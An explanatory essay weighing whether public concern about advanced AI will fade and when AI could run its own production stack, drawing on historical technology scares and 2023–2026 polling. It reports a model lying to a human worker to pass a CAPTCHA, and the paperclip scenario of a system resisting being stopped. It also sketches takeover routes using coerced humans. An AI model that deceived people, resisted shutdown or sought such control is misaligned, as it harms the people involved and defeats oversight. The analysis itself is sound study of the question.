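# Will concern about advanced AI last, and when could AI control production?

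## What does it mean to say that AI concern will pass, or that AI could control production?

Concern about advanced AI is the belief that future artificial intelligence systems could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Writers speculated about this long before electronic computers existed, but the concern became widespread only after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Two documents from the following spring are still often cited. As Brookings recounts in *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories in March 2023 to pause giant AI experiments. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

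Critics of the concern tend to make one of two claims, and some make both.

One view is that concern about AI is a passing enthusiasm. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes on society and industry, argues in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) that people lose interest in a predicted technological doom if it hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted it. The venture capital firm a16z describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of moral panics that included electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) starts from the premise that concern has already faded and that people have moved on to using AI for work, school and birthday parties.

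The other claim is that AI becomes dangerous only when machines can manufacture themselves and run the industry that sustains them. Today's systems run on chips in data centres that people build, power and repair. The journalist Timothy B. Lee has observed in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots are agile enough to fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. An AI system that got rid of the people who maintain it would presumably stop working soon afterwards. Critics who make this argument think the danger is decades or centuries away, while others expect machines to have these abilities within ten years.

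### Three questions that people run together

It's easy to slide from one question to another here. At least three are in play:

1. Will people go on worrying about advanced AI?
2. Are they right to worry?
3. If there is a danger, when could it arrive?

How long people worry about advanced AI depends on news, politics and boredom as well as evidence, but whether the worry is justified depends on what AI systems will be able to do and how they will use those abilities. Nuclear weapons show that people can worry far more or far less than the danger warrants.

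In the 1980s many people feared a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight for years and cause mass famine. That fear has mostly gone. Landau-Taylor thinks the climate models behind it were poor, but he attributes its decline mainly to the end of the Cold War, after which the media seldom raised the subject. Thousands of warheads still exist, though, and Landau-Taylor accepts that nuclear bombs could kill a hundred million people even without a nuclear winter.

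The cobalt bomb is the opposite case. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of a bomb whose fallout would stay lethal for years instead of days, and people came to fear that one war could kill everything on Earth. Weather scatters fallout far too unevenly for that, and nobody built such a bomb. The fear still lasted a decade or two, according to Landau-Taylor.

So a forecast that AI concern will fade, even a correct one, leaves open whether it ought to. The more careful critics accept this. Landau-Taylor wants readers to judge each prediction of doom on its technical merits, and a16z grants that a moral panic can inflate a worry that was legitimate to begin with. (There is one way in which fading interest does carry information. If people lost interest because dated predictions failed, the failures count against whatever argument produced the dates. They count much less against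 the claim that the thing could happen at all.)

Some people think advanced AI will eventually deserve attention but is not a priority now. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, said in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that AI will be a big part of the world when it arrives and will at some point deserve a fair bit of effort. He objects to spending that effort now because he thinks human-level AI is probably at least a century away. Brookings similarly argues that developers will have to solve the problem before they build systems of general intelligence, but that other harms from AI are more urgent.

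Timing also affects public concern. Hanson worries that if people hear warnings for years before the danger is close, they will come to see them as scaremongering and ignore the ones that matter.

### What the worry is

The worry starts from an ordinary engineering failure and does not require a machine that is conscious or hates anyone. A developer specifies a task in a way that a system can satisfy without doing what the developer meant. Brookings gives the example of a program that learned to play a computer racing game. Its developers rewarded it for points, assuming it would then try to win the race, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of heading for the finish.

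In a game this is funny. The concern is about the same failure in a system that is far more capable and acts in the world. The best-known illustration is a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and it goes roughly like this:

- Someone gives a system that greatly outperforms people at almost everything the goal of making paper clips.
- The system takes resources away from other activities, since more resources mean more paper clips.
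- People try to stop it.
- If they succeeded there would be fewer paper clips, so the system acts to prevent them, and it is better at this than they are.

A good enough planner will adopt the goals of surviving and gathering resources even if nobody gave it those goals, because both are useful for almost any other goal. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, regards survival as the most dangerous of such subgoals.

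People dispute whether real systems will have goals of this sort and pursue them this hard. Small versions of the failure have occurred outside games. Brookings describes a test in which researchers told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to get past a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out) by hiring a human. The model told the worker that it was a person with impaired vision, a lie the researchers had not asked for. But it was still doing the job they had assigned, which is very different from having lasting aims of its own.

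AI takeover would be the large-scale version, in which AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against people's will. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, an essay that sets out the standard argument and objections to it, describes a fast route and a slow one. Superhuman systems might destroy humanity rapidly, through new technology, strategic scheming or a cycle of self-improvement. Or they might gradually accumulate power and resources until people no longer decide what happens. Takeover need not mean extinction, which is important to the claim that AI could control production.

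### The production stack and self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, finds "takeover" confusing to forecast because it is unclear what would count. She is also dissatisfied with the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and at least one commentator has argued that a model already on sale meets that definition. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a physical milestone instead.

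She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the infrastructure they run on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She calls this infrastructure the AI production stack, and it includes everything needed to make and run AI. It begins with mines for high-purity quartz. Factories turn the quartz into silicon wafers, other factories use lithography machines to make the wafers into chips, and the chips go into very large data centers with their own power supply. Robots would have to build and maintain all of it.

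Clara Collier, who moderated a debate between Cotra and Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, found it very hard to separate what supports AI from the rest of the economy. She pointed out that somebody also has to mine the other ores and move everything around.

The definition is hard to meet. Just to stay switched on, the machines would have to repair and eventually replace power lines, buildings and chips as they wore out. To multiply, they could at first rewrite their software to fit more copies on the same hardware, but once those gains ran out they would need more hardware. To keep growing, they would have to find new materials and sources of energy as the old ones ran short, and cope with the heat and pollution from their factories.

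Whether an AI system counts as self-sufficient also depends on what people have built. Suppose a system could run power stations, but people still run all of them. If those people vanished, the grid might fail before the system got robots into place, in which case it would not count as self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is a good feature of the definition, since she expects companies to automate the stack about as soon as they can. Lee, who has spent years reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks that going from a working prototype to a large, reliable fleet takes much longer than people expect. Cotra concedes that there will probably be a period when robots are everywhere, a few humans still do odd jobs, and nobody can be sure whether those humans are replaceable.

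A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone like this will arrive. A useful timeline gives probabilities by date (10 per cent by one year, 50 per cent by a later one) and defines the milestone exactly, because two people who seem to disagree about "AI" may be forecasting different events. Cotra and Lee forecast the same event, but their forecasts still differ by decades.

### Three senses of "controlling production"

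An AI system could control production by telling people what to do. Cotra imagines workers wearing head cameras and earpieces. The system sees what they see and talks them through each job, so they need no specialist training. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

AI control of production through human workers could come earliest because it avoids the hardest engineering. Nobody has to invent a mechanical hand as good as a human one, or a robot that works for thirty years. Billions of people already exist, and their bodies heal and fit into crawl spaces. The system would need knowledge, judgement and people who comply. Compliance is an obvious weak point, and Lee says he hopes people would not put up with it. Another is the number of workers needed. Cotra asked whether a thousand might be enough to sustain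 an AI population, and Lee thought it would take more like tens of millions, because the jobs are scattered around the world.

In a second sense, AI controls production by operating automated plants that people own. Parts of industry are already close to this. Cotra mentions almost fully automated factories where someone still picks things up and puts them down. The AI system runs the machines from day to day, while a company owns the site, buys the inputs and can in principle shut it down. The system then has roughly the control of a hired manager. How much control this gives it depends on whether the owners could still run the plant, or safely stop it, without the system. Lee expects a long period of this kind, in which specialised machines do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and the firm hires a person for the rest, because a person is cheaper than a machine that could do it.

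The remaining sense is production that needs no people. Self-sufficient AI requires this, and it is the hardest of the three to achieve because every task must be automated. A firm that has automated 99 per cent of a job has most of the savings and can reasonably stop there. But if people disappear, an economy that is 99 per cent automated may halt because nobody does the last 1 per cent. The leftover tasks also tend to be awkward. Lee's examples are mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect fibre-optic cable. If a necessary material comes from a mine in Chile, a person or robot has to be there when the machinery jams.

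AI would need know-how as well as hands to control production. Lee asks what would happen if every employee in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but never wrote down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on that knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable, or that the systems will be capable enough to work it out again by reading, experimenting and doing the work badly at first. Both replies assume a good deal of progress that hasn't happened yet, and she says her forecast depends on it.

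The three senses differ partly in how many people AI still needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and she would like someone to track that number as it shrinks. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI system trying to take over might need only a small group of coerced people or willing defectors. If AI systems killed everyone before the number reached zero, they would also destroy themselves. But Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep power while people still did key physical work.

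### Butler and Čapek

The idea of machines that reproduce and displace people is much older than computers. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer, Samuel Butler, who later became a well-known novelist, argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people were building their own successors. He thought that until machines had reproductive organs, of a kind he could hardly imagine, they would be "entirely dependent upon man" for the survival of their species. If mankind came to an end, they would be as badly off as people would be without animals, or worse. He still expected machines to rule, in the first of the three senses above, supremacy with a human workforce. People would feed and repair them, help to produce their young, and live about as well as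 horses and dogs do under human care.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, artificial workers made of a synthetic living substance revolt before they can do without people. In the 1923 English version, they kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. That same day, one of the humans burns both copies of the formula for making robots, which the builder does not know. A year later, the robots have dug a billion tons of coal and have nine million spindles running day and night, but their machines produce only shapeless lumps when they try to make new robots. Eight million robots have died in that year, and the survivors expect none to be left within twenty years.

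## Did earlier fears of technological catastrophe fade, and why?

Most earlier fears of technological catastrophe faded. Since the First World War, people have expected bombers, fallout, famine, pollution and unemployment to wreck industrial civilisation, but none has. Robin Hanson and Ben Landau-Taylor both draw lessons about AI from this history, Hanson mostly from fears that machines will take everyone's job and Landau-Taylor mostly from fears that technology will destroy everything.

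### Hanson's bursts of concern

After ChatGPT's release, Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that bursts of anxiety about automation have come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. He says each burst starts with impressive demonstrations of machines doing things no machine could do before, which lead many people to conclude, so far always wrongly, that machines will soon do all human work.

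Hanson was once one of these people. In *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a Future of Life Institute interview, he recalled that as a graduate student in Chicago he read about an AI program called Eurisko. He believed the excited forecasts in the press and moved to Silicon Valley in 1984 to join in. He spent nine years in AI research.

He thinks demonstrations mislead people because they don't appreciate how many different things a human worker does. He told AI Impacts that people in the 1960s reasoned that anything able to play chess had to be smart, so a machine that mastered chess could surely do everything else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else.

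Hanson also suggests why rapid progress in computing hasn't caused a sudden loss of jobs. In a post quoted in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way*, he proposes that jobs differ enormously in how good a machine must be to take them over, and that they may be spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude. Suppose, for illustration, that the hardest job needs a machine 10^20 times better than the easiest one does, and that machines get ten times better every five years. Machines would then take over another twentieth of jobs every five years, so replacing everyone would take a century even though the machines improve exponentially.

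If many jobs required about the same level of ability, they would be automated at around the same time instead of gradually. Hanson (2015), in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, replied that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement held fairly steady, so there was no particular reason to expect a large cluster of jobs just beyond the current abilities of computers. He later analysed about 900 kinds of American job from 1999 to 2019 and found that automation had not accelerated and that the features that made a job easy to automate had not changed.

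The historical argument can also give a rough probability. Hanson told the Future of Life Institute that if people have made the same kind of forecast five times and it failed each time, the chance that it's right this time is maybe no more than one in five. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1/7, or about 14 per cent.) Hanson conceded that one in five could still be big enough to deserve attention. So even a strong version of this argument leaves a probability most people would take seriously if the outcome were a catastrophe.

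### How regular are the bursts?

The three-decade rhythm is only approximate, and alarms about automation have been so frequent that one can find a burst near almost any date. In 2019 Hanson listed booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, plus the one then under way. In 2022 he listed the 1910s, 1930s, 1960s, 1980s to 90s, and 2010s. Pessimists Archive's *Robots have been about to take all*, a collection of old press coverage, includes alarm about automation from nearly every decade from the 1920s on. The president of the Rockefeller Foundation worried about it in 1922. In 1955 President Eisenhower complained that the same groundless fears had plagued people for 150 years. The New York Times ran the headline "A Robot is After your Job" in the 1980s.

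Fears do seem to have peaked at times, though. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, searched a large collection of English-language books and found that the phrase "technological unemployment" came into frequent use in the 1920s and during the Great Depression. Economists had a related debate in the 1960s.

Demonstrations probably didn't set off every burst of worry, either. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, observe that worries about technology have often appeared when economic growth was flagging. A recession makes unemployment visible, and machines are an obvious thing to blame. But weak growth can't be the only cause, since the worry has also been common in decent times. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) describes a speech from 1927, when unemployment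 was 3.9 per cent, in which the US labor secretary, James Davis, worried about workers displaced by machinery.

Hanson's rhythm has failed one clear test. In the podcast he said the world was near the end of the 2010s AI boom, "or after the peak at least". The Future of Life Institute published the episode on 24 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT six days later.

He had also said that the most direct sign of a coming revolution would be customers paying for the new systems, and he had bet a colleague that OpenAI's GPT language models would bring in less than $1 billion. He said forecasters put the odds at about even. Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), a question on whether revenue would stay below that figure until 2025, resolved "No". OpenAI's revenue in 2025 alone was $13.1 billion, according to a CNBC figure cited in the discussion *Our bet on whether the AI market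 will crash*.

This shows that Hanson misjudged the boom, but not that machines are about to take all the jobs. His bets on the wider economy have done better. In 2015 he bet at 12 to 1 that labour's share of American income wouldn't fall below 40 per cent by 2025, and it was still above 50 per cent.

### Landau-Taylor's lifecycle

Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium covers fears of destruction. He thinks the demand for technological apocalypses exceeds the supply, and that the popular ones go through the same steps:

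1. Intellectuals describe a phenomenon that would destroy civilisation if taken to its extreme. The reasoning is usually sound, given its assumptions. Enough radioactive cobalt dusted over the whole Earth really would kill everyone outside a shelter. The public takes no notice.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two. This takes looser assumptions, which the careful ones state openly. Landau-Taylor's examples for AI include the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, whose authors later added a prominent note that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were 2028 to 2032.
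3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and drop the caveats. The public remembers that respectable experts are worried, but not exactly what they think.
4. After twenty or thirty years without an apocalypse, most people lose interest. Nobody announces that the danger has passed.

The move from step 1 to step 2 bears on whether the danger is real, not steps 3 and 4, which are about publicity. Landau-Taylor says that people go from "this is possible in principle" to "this is happening soon" without justifying it, and that elaborate models hide the gap. If that's true of AI, it's a serious problem for short timelines, but showing it would require examining the forecasts.

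His figure of twenty or thirty years fits his own cases only roughly:

| Fear | When it caught on | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| War with ever deadlier weapons | After 1918 | A world war began in 1939 |
| Lethal fallout everywhere | 1950 | Faded after a decade or two |
| Mass famine | 1968 | The 1970s passed without it |
| Nuclear winter | 1980s | Mostly faded after the Cold War ended in 1991 |
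| Uninhabitable warming | Late 1980s | Still strong in 2021, by his account |

People did not lose interest in the interwar fear of a catastrophic war. The war came, and although it was smaller than the prophets expected, it was terrible enough that they felt vindicated. Fear of global warming has lasted more than thirty years, and American polling shows little sign of the loss of interest he describes. In Gallup's 2025 survey, a record 48 per cent of Americans expected warming to pose a serious threat to them in their lifetimes. That is a much milder belief than expecting the end of the world, so he could be right about the most extreme version. Fear of nuclear war as a whole lasted from 1945 to about 1991, so it fits the pattern only if one counts blast, fallout and nuclear winter as separate fears.

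Some of his other history needs correcting. He says that concern in the 1860s that Britain would run out of coal made almost no impression on the public. But William Stanley Jevons's book *The Coal Question* (1865) impressed the chancellor, William Gladstone, and the government set up a royal commission on coal supplies in 1866. He treats *The Limits to Growth* (1972) as a failed prophecy, but the book predicted that the limits would arrive within a hundred years, and that period isn't over. He also says industrial pollution is mostly solved. That's a reasonable description of smog in London or Pittsburgh, but the World Health Organization still attributes millions of early deaths a year to outdoor air pollution.

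These corrections don't ruin the main observation. Many educated people have expected civilisation to end within their lifetimes, and it hasn't.

### Why attention moves on

The economist Anthony Downs had a different explanation of fading interest. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) he described an "issue-attention cycle" for domestic problems in the United States:

1. A problem exists, and may be quite bad, but only specialists care about it.
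2. Some dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can fix the problem if it tries.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, including what they would have to give up.
4. Some become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and another issue is usually entering stage 2 by then.
5. The problem drifts into a long limbo, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs thought only some issues go through this cycle. He thought it likely when most people don't suffer from the problem themselves, the arrangements that cause the problem benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is no longer exciting to watch.

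Landau-Taylor says people leave because the predicted disaster doesn't come, while Downs says they can leave even as it's happening, because the remedy is expensive and news coverage has shifted to other subjects. But the agencies and laws from stage 2 often survive. The US Environmental Protection Agency, created in 1970, went on regulating after public excitement had cooled. A fear can therefore lose public attention and still have a large effect on the danger.

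Neither account explains very well why similar fears return. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, offers an explanation based on worries about what radio, television, video games and social media do to children. In her account, parents become alarmed as a new technology spreads, and politicians take up their concern but leave scientists to investigate it. The scientists start almost from scratch, because earlier research concerned a different technology and produced little general theory. Good results take years, and by then children have moved on to something newer and the process starts again.

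Orben's account doesn't imply that the worries are false. Often nobody found out in time whether they were true. The account also concerns everyday harms, which researchers can at least measure in the people affected, so it is hard to apply to a disaster that hasn't happened.

The economist Robert Shiller treats the spread of such stories as an epidemic in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradation Then and Now* (2019). A story grows while people pass it on faster than others forget it, and fades when they forget it faster. It can then mutate and spread again. One of his examples is Robert Theobald, who argued in 1963 that government should give everyone an income. For a while Theobald was more famous than the leading economists Kenneth Arrow and Paul Samuelson, but now hardly anyone has heard of him. The idea of a guaranteed income, though, returned to politics with the next wave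 of worry about machines.

### The cases, sorted by what happened to the danger

If one wants to learn about danger from the historical record, the length of time people worried is less useful than why they stopped.

**Some forecasts were wrong.** Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by stating flatly that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people that decade, a small fraction of what he predicted. World population has more than doubled since, but food production has grown faster, partly because plant breeders were already working on the problem. Ehrlich had extrapolated the demand for food but badly underestimated the supply. India's wheat harvest, for example, rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970 as farmers adopted new high-yield varieties.

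There was also a scare about automation in the 1960s. In March 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Johnson a memo warning that technology would soon create mass unemployment. Johnson appointed a national commission, which concluded that "technology destroys jobs, but not work", according to *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024). American unemployment then fell for most of the decade, and *More than programming?* (2023) puts the number of jobs added since 1964 at over 70 million.

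The robots of the time couldn't have taken over anyway. The first industrial robot, Unimate, started work at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961, picking up red-hot door handles and dropping them in cooling liquid. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), its success peaked when it later poured a beer on The Tonight Show. Labour was plentiful, the robots were expensive, and manufacturers weren't interested.

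Later evidence mostly supports the commission. *Technology and jobs* (2022) reviewed 127 studies of industrial economies since the 1980s and found that the net effect of technology on employment was positive more often than negative. But even when total employment grows, the fear can be justified for particular workers. Frey (2019) argues in *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* that anxiety was justified in the industrial revolution and is again now, because many workers no longer share in the gains.

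**Some dangers were real, and people acted to reduce them.** In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later and phased the gases out. A United Nations assessment released in 2023 expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Industry supplied the substitutes, but a treaty forced their use, so Landau-Taylor is only partly right to credit the ordinary working of industry with solving problems like this. In 2009 a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world without the ban and found two-thirds of the ozone gone by 2065.

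The year-2000 bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and fixing them, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. This could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger was never large. Sceptics point out that countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had little trouble. But some programs that people missed did fail, including one in Sheffield that miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Probably the bug was real and some of the spending was unnecessary.

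When people fix a problem in time, it looks like a false alarm to anyone who remembers only that people were frightened and nothing happened. Counting ozone depletion as a failed prediction makes worry look useless, even though worry led people to remove the danger.

**Attention faded although the danger remained.** Nuclear war is again the clearest case. The number of warheads fell from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now, which is still enough for a catastrophe.

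Landau-Taylor thinks evidence has also weakened the case for nuclear winter, and in part it has. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 didn't rise as high as some scientists had feared. He also cites smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017, which disappeared from the stratosphere faster than models predicted. A 2019 paper in Science by Pengfei Yu and colleagues found that this smoke lasted 40 per cent less time than in a standard model, but also that sunlight heated the soot and lifted the plume from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. Nuclear winter depends on this lifting. Experts still disagree, mainly about how much soot burning cities would produce. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in Nature Food that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. That estimate depends on a large amount of soot and may well be too high,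 but the question is open.

**Some technologies never arrived.** In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build copies of themselves from ordinary matter. If one copied itself without limit, its descendants could consume all life on Earth, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". The idea reached its widest audience after the computer scientist Bill Joy published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired in 2000. Chemists disputed whether such machines were possible. In 2004, Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, argued that manufacturing with molecules wouldn't need free-roaming replicators, so nobody would have a good reason to build one and an accident was unlikely.

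Landau-Taylor lists grey goo among the fears that stayed niche. The comparison with AI is useful because both involve machines that reproduce. Interest in grey goo fell while nobody came close to building it and no company was selling an early version. The case is a poor guide to AI while AI systems keep improving, but it would be a good one if progress stalled for decades.

### What can one infer about AI?

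The answer depends on what one counts AI as an example of. Statisticians call this choosing a reference class, the set of past cases from which one estimates how a new case will turn out. Several are available:

- Predictions that technology would soon end civilisation. None has come true.
- Predictions that a new kind of weapon would kill civilians on a huge scale. Some have, including the interwar warnings about bombing cities.
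- Predictions that machines would soon match people at everything. They have failed so far, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates.
- Arrivals of a more capable species. Other human species disappeared as modern humans spread, and so did many of the large animals of Australia and the Americas, though researchers dispute how much of this was humans' doing.

The record for jobs has the same problem. Workers have always found new work, but for a long time horses did too. Shiller notes that the economist Wassily Leontief made this comparison famous. *More than programming?* points out that a horse in 1900 might have felt safe from technological change. Engines then took over nearly everything horses did. Whether people are now like the workers of 1964 or the horses of 1900 depends on whether there will still be tasks they do better or more cheaply than machines. *AI and the Economy*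 (2026) leaves open whether AI will follow the earlier pattern.

Hanson argues for preferring broad classes. Advocates of an unusual claim study it constantly, while sceptics have other things to do, so the advocates will sound better informed whether or not they're right. Every such group also has reasons why its own case is different. An outsider who can't judge the details can at least ask how often similar groups have been right. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide which groups are similar. In a LessWrong discussion, *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a commenter who expects AI alarm to prove exaggerated, as with most technologies, says the whole disagreement depends on how special AI is. Answering that requires examining AI itself, because past technologies can't settle it.

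A separate problem is that humanity's survival may not show that past dangers were small, because nobody can observe their own extinction. Suppose humanity faced five dangers. If each had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would survive all five only about 3 per cent of the time. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it would survive 95 per cent of the time. On these figures, survival favours the smaller risk by about 30 to 1. But anyone estimating the risk will find that humanity survived, whichever risk was the true one. If this objection is right, the ratio falls to 1 to 1, and survival is no evidence about the size of the risk.

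Philosophers dispute whether humanity's survival is evidence that the risks were small, since we couldn't have observed the alternative. One argument is that it is evidence, because survival was more likely if the risks were small. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen has good reason to suspect they meant to miss, even though he couldn't have observed his own death.

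Survivors can also observe smaller disasters. If technology often came close to killing everyone, it would probably have killed a third of the population now and then, and people would remember. The worst case in the past century is the Second World War, which killed around 3 per cent of the world's population. Landau-Taylor points out that it killed about the same share of Europe's population as the Thirty Years' War did in the 17th century. There have also been near misses, including one in 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. The record is evidence that industrial technology doesn't routinely cause collapse, but it is much weaker evidence about a danger that has no small versions, or that needs a technology nobody has built yet.

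### When would the fear of AI expire?

If the fear of AI lasts Landau-Taylor's twenty to thirty years, its end date depends on when we start counting. A small community was already worried about AI in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, its most influential writer, co-founded an institute on the subject. Counting from then, the fear would end between 2020 and 2030 and should be dying about now. But Landau-Taylor says the fear became popular with ChatGPT in 2022, which gives an end date between 2042 and 2052.

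The later range is the right one for his theory, because the theory is about the public, and the public wasn't worried in 2000. On that reading, he isn't predicting that concern will collapse in the 2020s. If polls showed concern already fading, the decline would be much faster than he describes, and another explanation, perhaps Downs's, would fit better.

Nuclear fear moved from blast to fallout to soot, and Landau-Taylor counts each as a new fear with its own starting date. If people in 2045 worry about AI for a reason nobody has thought of yet, he could call that a new fear, while a critic could say the old one had lasted. The theory would also need a rule for telling these apart before anyone could test it.

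The theory also assumes that AI will have twenty or thirty years to disappoint people. Many of those who are worried expect dangerous systems within that time. If they're right, the danger will arrive before the public has had time to lose interest, and if they're wrong, their failed predictions will probably do a lot to make the public lose interest, as the theory says it will.

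## Is concern about advanced AI fading or growing?

Concern about advanced AI is not fading, at least in the United States, where pollsters have asked about it most. It rose quickly in 2023, fell on some measures in 2024, and had returned to about its earlier peak by the first half of 2026. Researchers' opinions have changed less. Governments began to focus on the danger in 2023, then mostly shifted their focus to competition in 2025. AI companies have at different times called for rules, lobbied against them, weakened their own commitments and stopped some of their own work.

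### Polls that repeat a question

Most polls on AI are run only once, and Our World in Data points out that comparable figures over a long period are rare. Three American poll series are good enough to show whether concern is growing or fading.

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 in 2022, 52 in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The latest survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the changes since 2023 are too small to mean much.

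Nearly all of the rise in concern came within eight months. Pew's December 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's release and found almost no change from the year before (Pew Research Center, 2026). By the start of August 2023, concern had risen 14 points. The launch itself apparently worried few people. Concern grew later, perhaps because people used chatbots or heard the public warnings in spring 2023, but Pew's question doesn't distinguish between these causes.

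Although overall concern has been flat since 2023, it has also moved in opposite directions in two age groups. The share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 to 47 per cent. The rise in the younger group has more than made up for the fall in the older one.

Gallup and Bentley University poll Americans on whether AI does more harm than good. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 40 per cent said it did in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. Young adults' views changed most here too, with the share who said so rising from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026.

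Neither question is about losing control of AI, so someone who dislikes chatbots in schools would count as concerned in both. The closest series to that subject is from the polling company YouGov, which asks how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date of survey | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
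| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

YouGov published the first of these figures. The second comes from YouGov (2023) and is the sum of the first two of five unlabelled answers, assuming they are in the usual order. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported the low point in late 2024. YouGov (2025) reported 37 per cent for March 2025 and 43 per cent for June, and the latest figure is from YouGov (2026). The margins of error are about four points, so the difference between 43 and 45 per cent may be noise, but the fall to 36 per cent and the recovery are probably real.

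The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's premise that people had stopped talking about an AI apocalypse doesn't fit 2026, though it would have been a fair description of the winter of 2024–25.

The recovery has been uneven between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives worried about this in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61 per cent and 44 per cent. This divide could make the concern last longer, since political parties keep their own issues going, but it could also make the concern harder to act on. The political divide over climate change in America has had both effects.

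### Why the headline numbers differ so much

In September and early October 2026, after a series of warnings from inside the industry, several pollsters asked Americans about extinction and got very different answers:

- 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, in a survey of 2,064 people by the research firm Public First for Politico.
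- 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, in the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

These results are compatible. A person who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction could reasonably be concerned and call the risk moderate rather than high. "Concerned" is especially ambiguous because it can mean that someone thinks an outcome is likely or only that it would be terrible.

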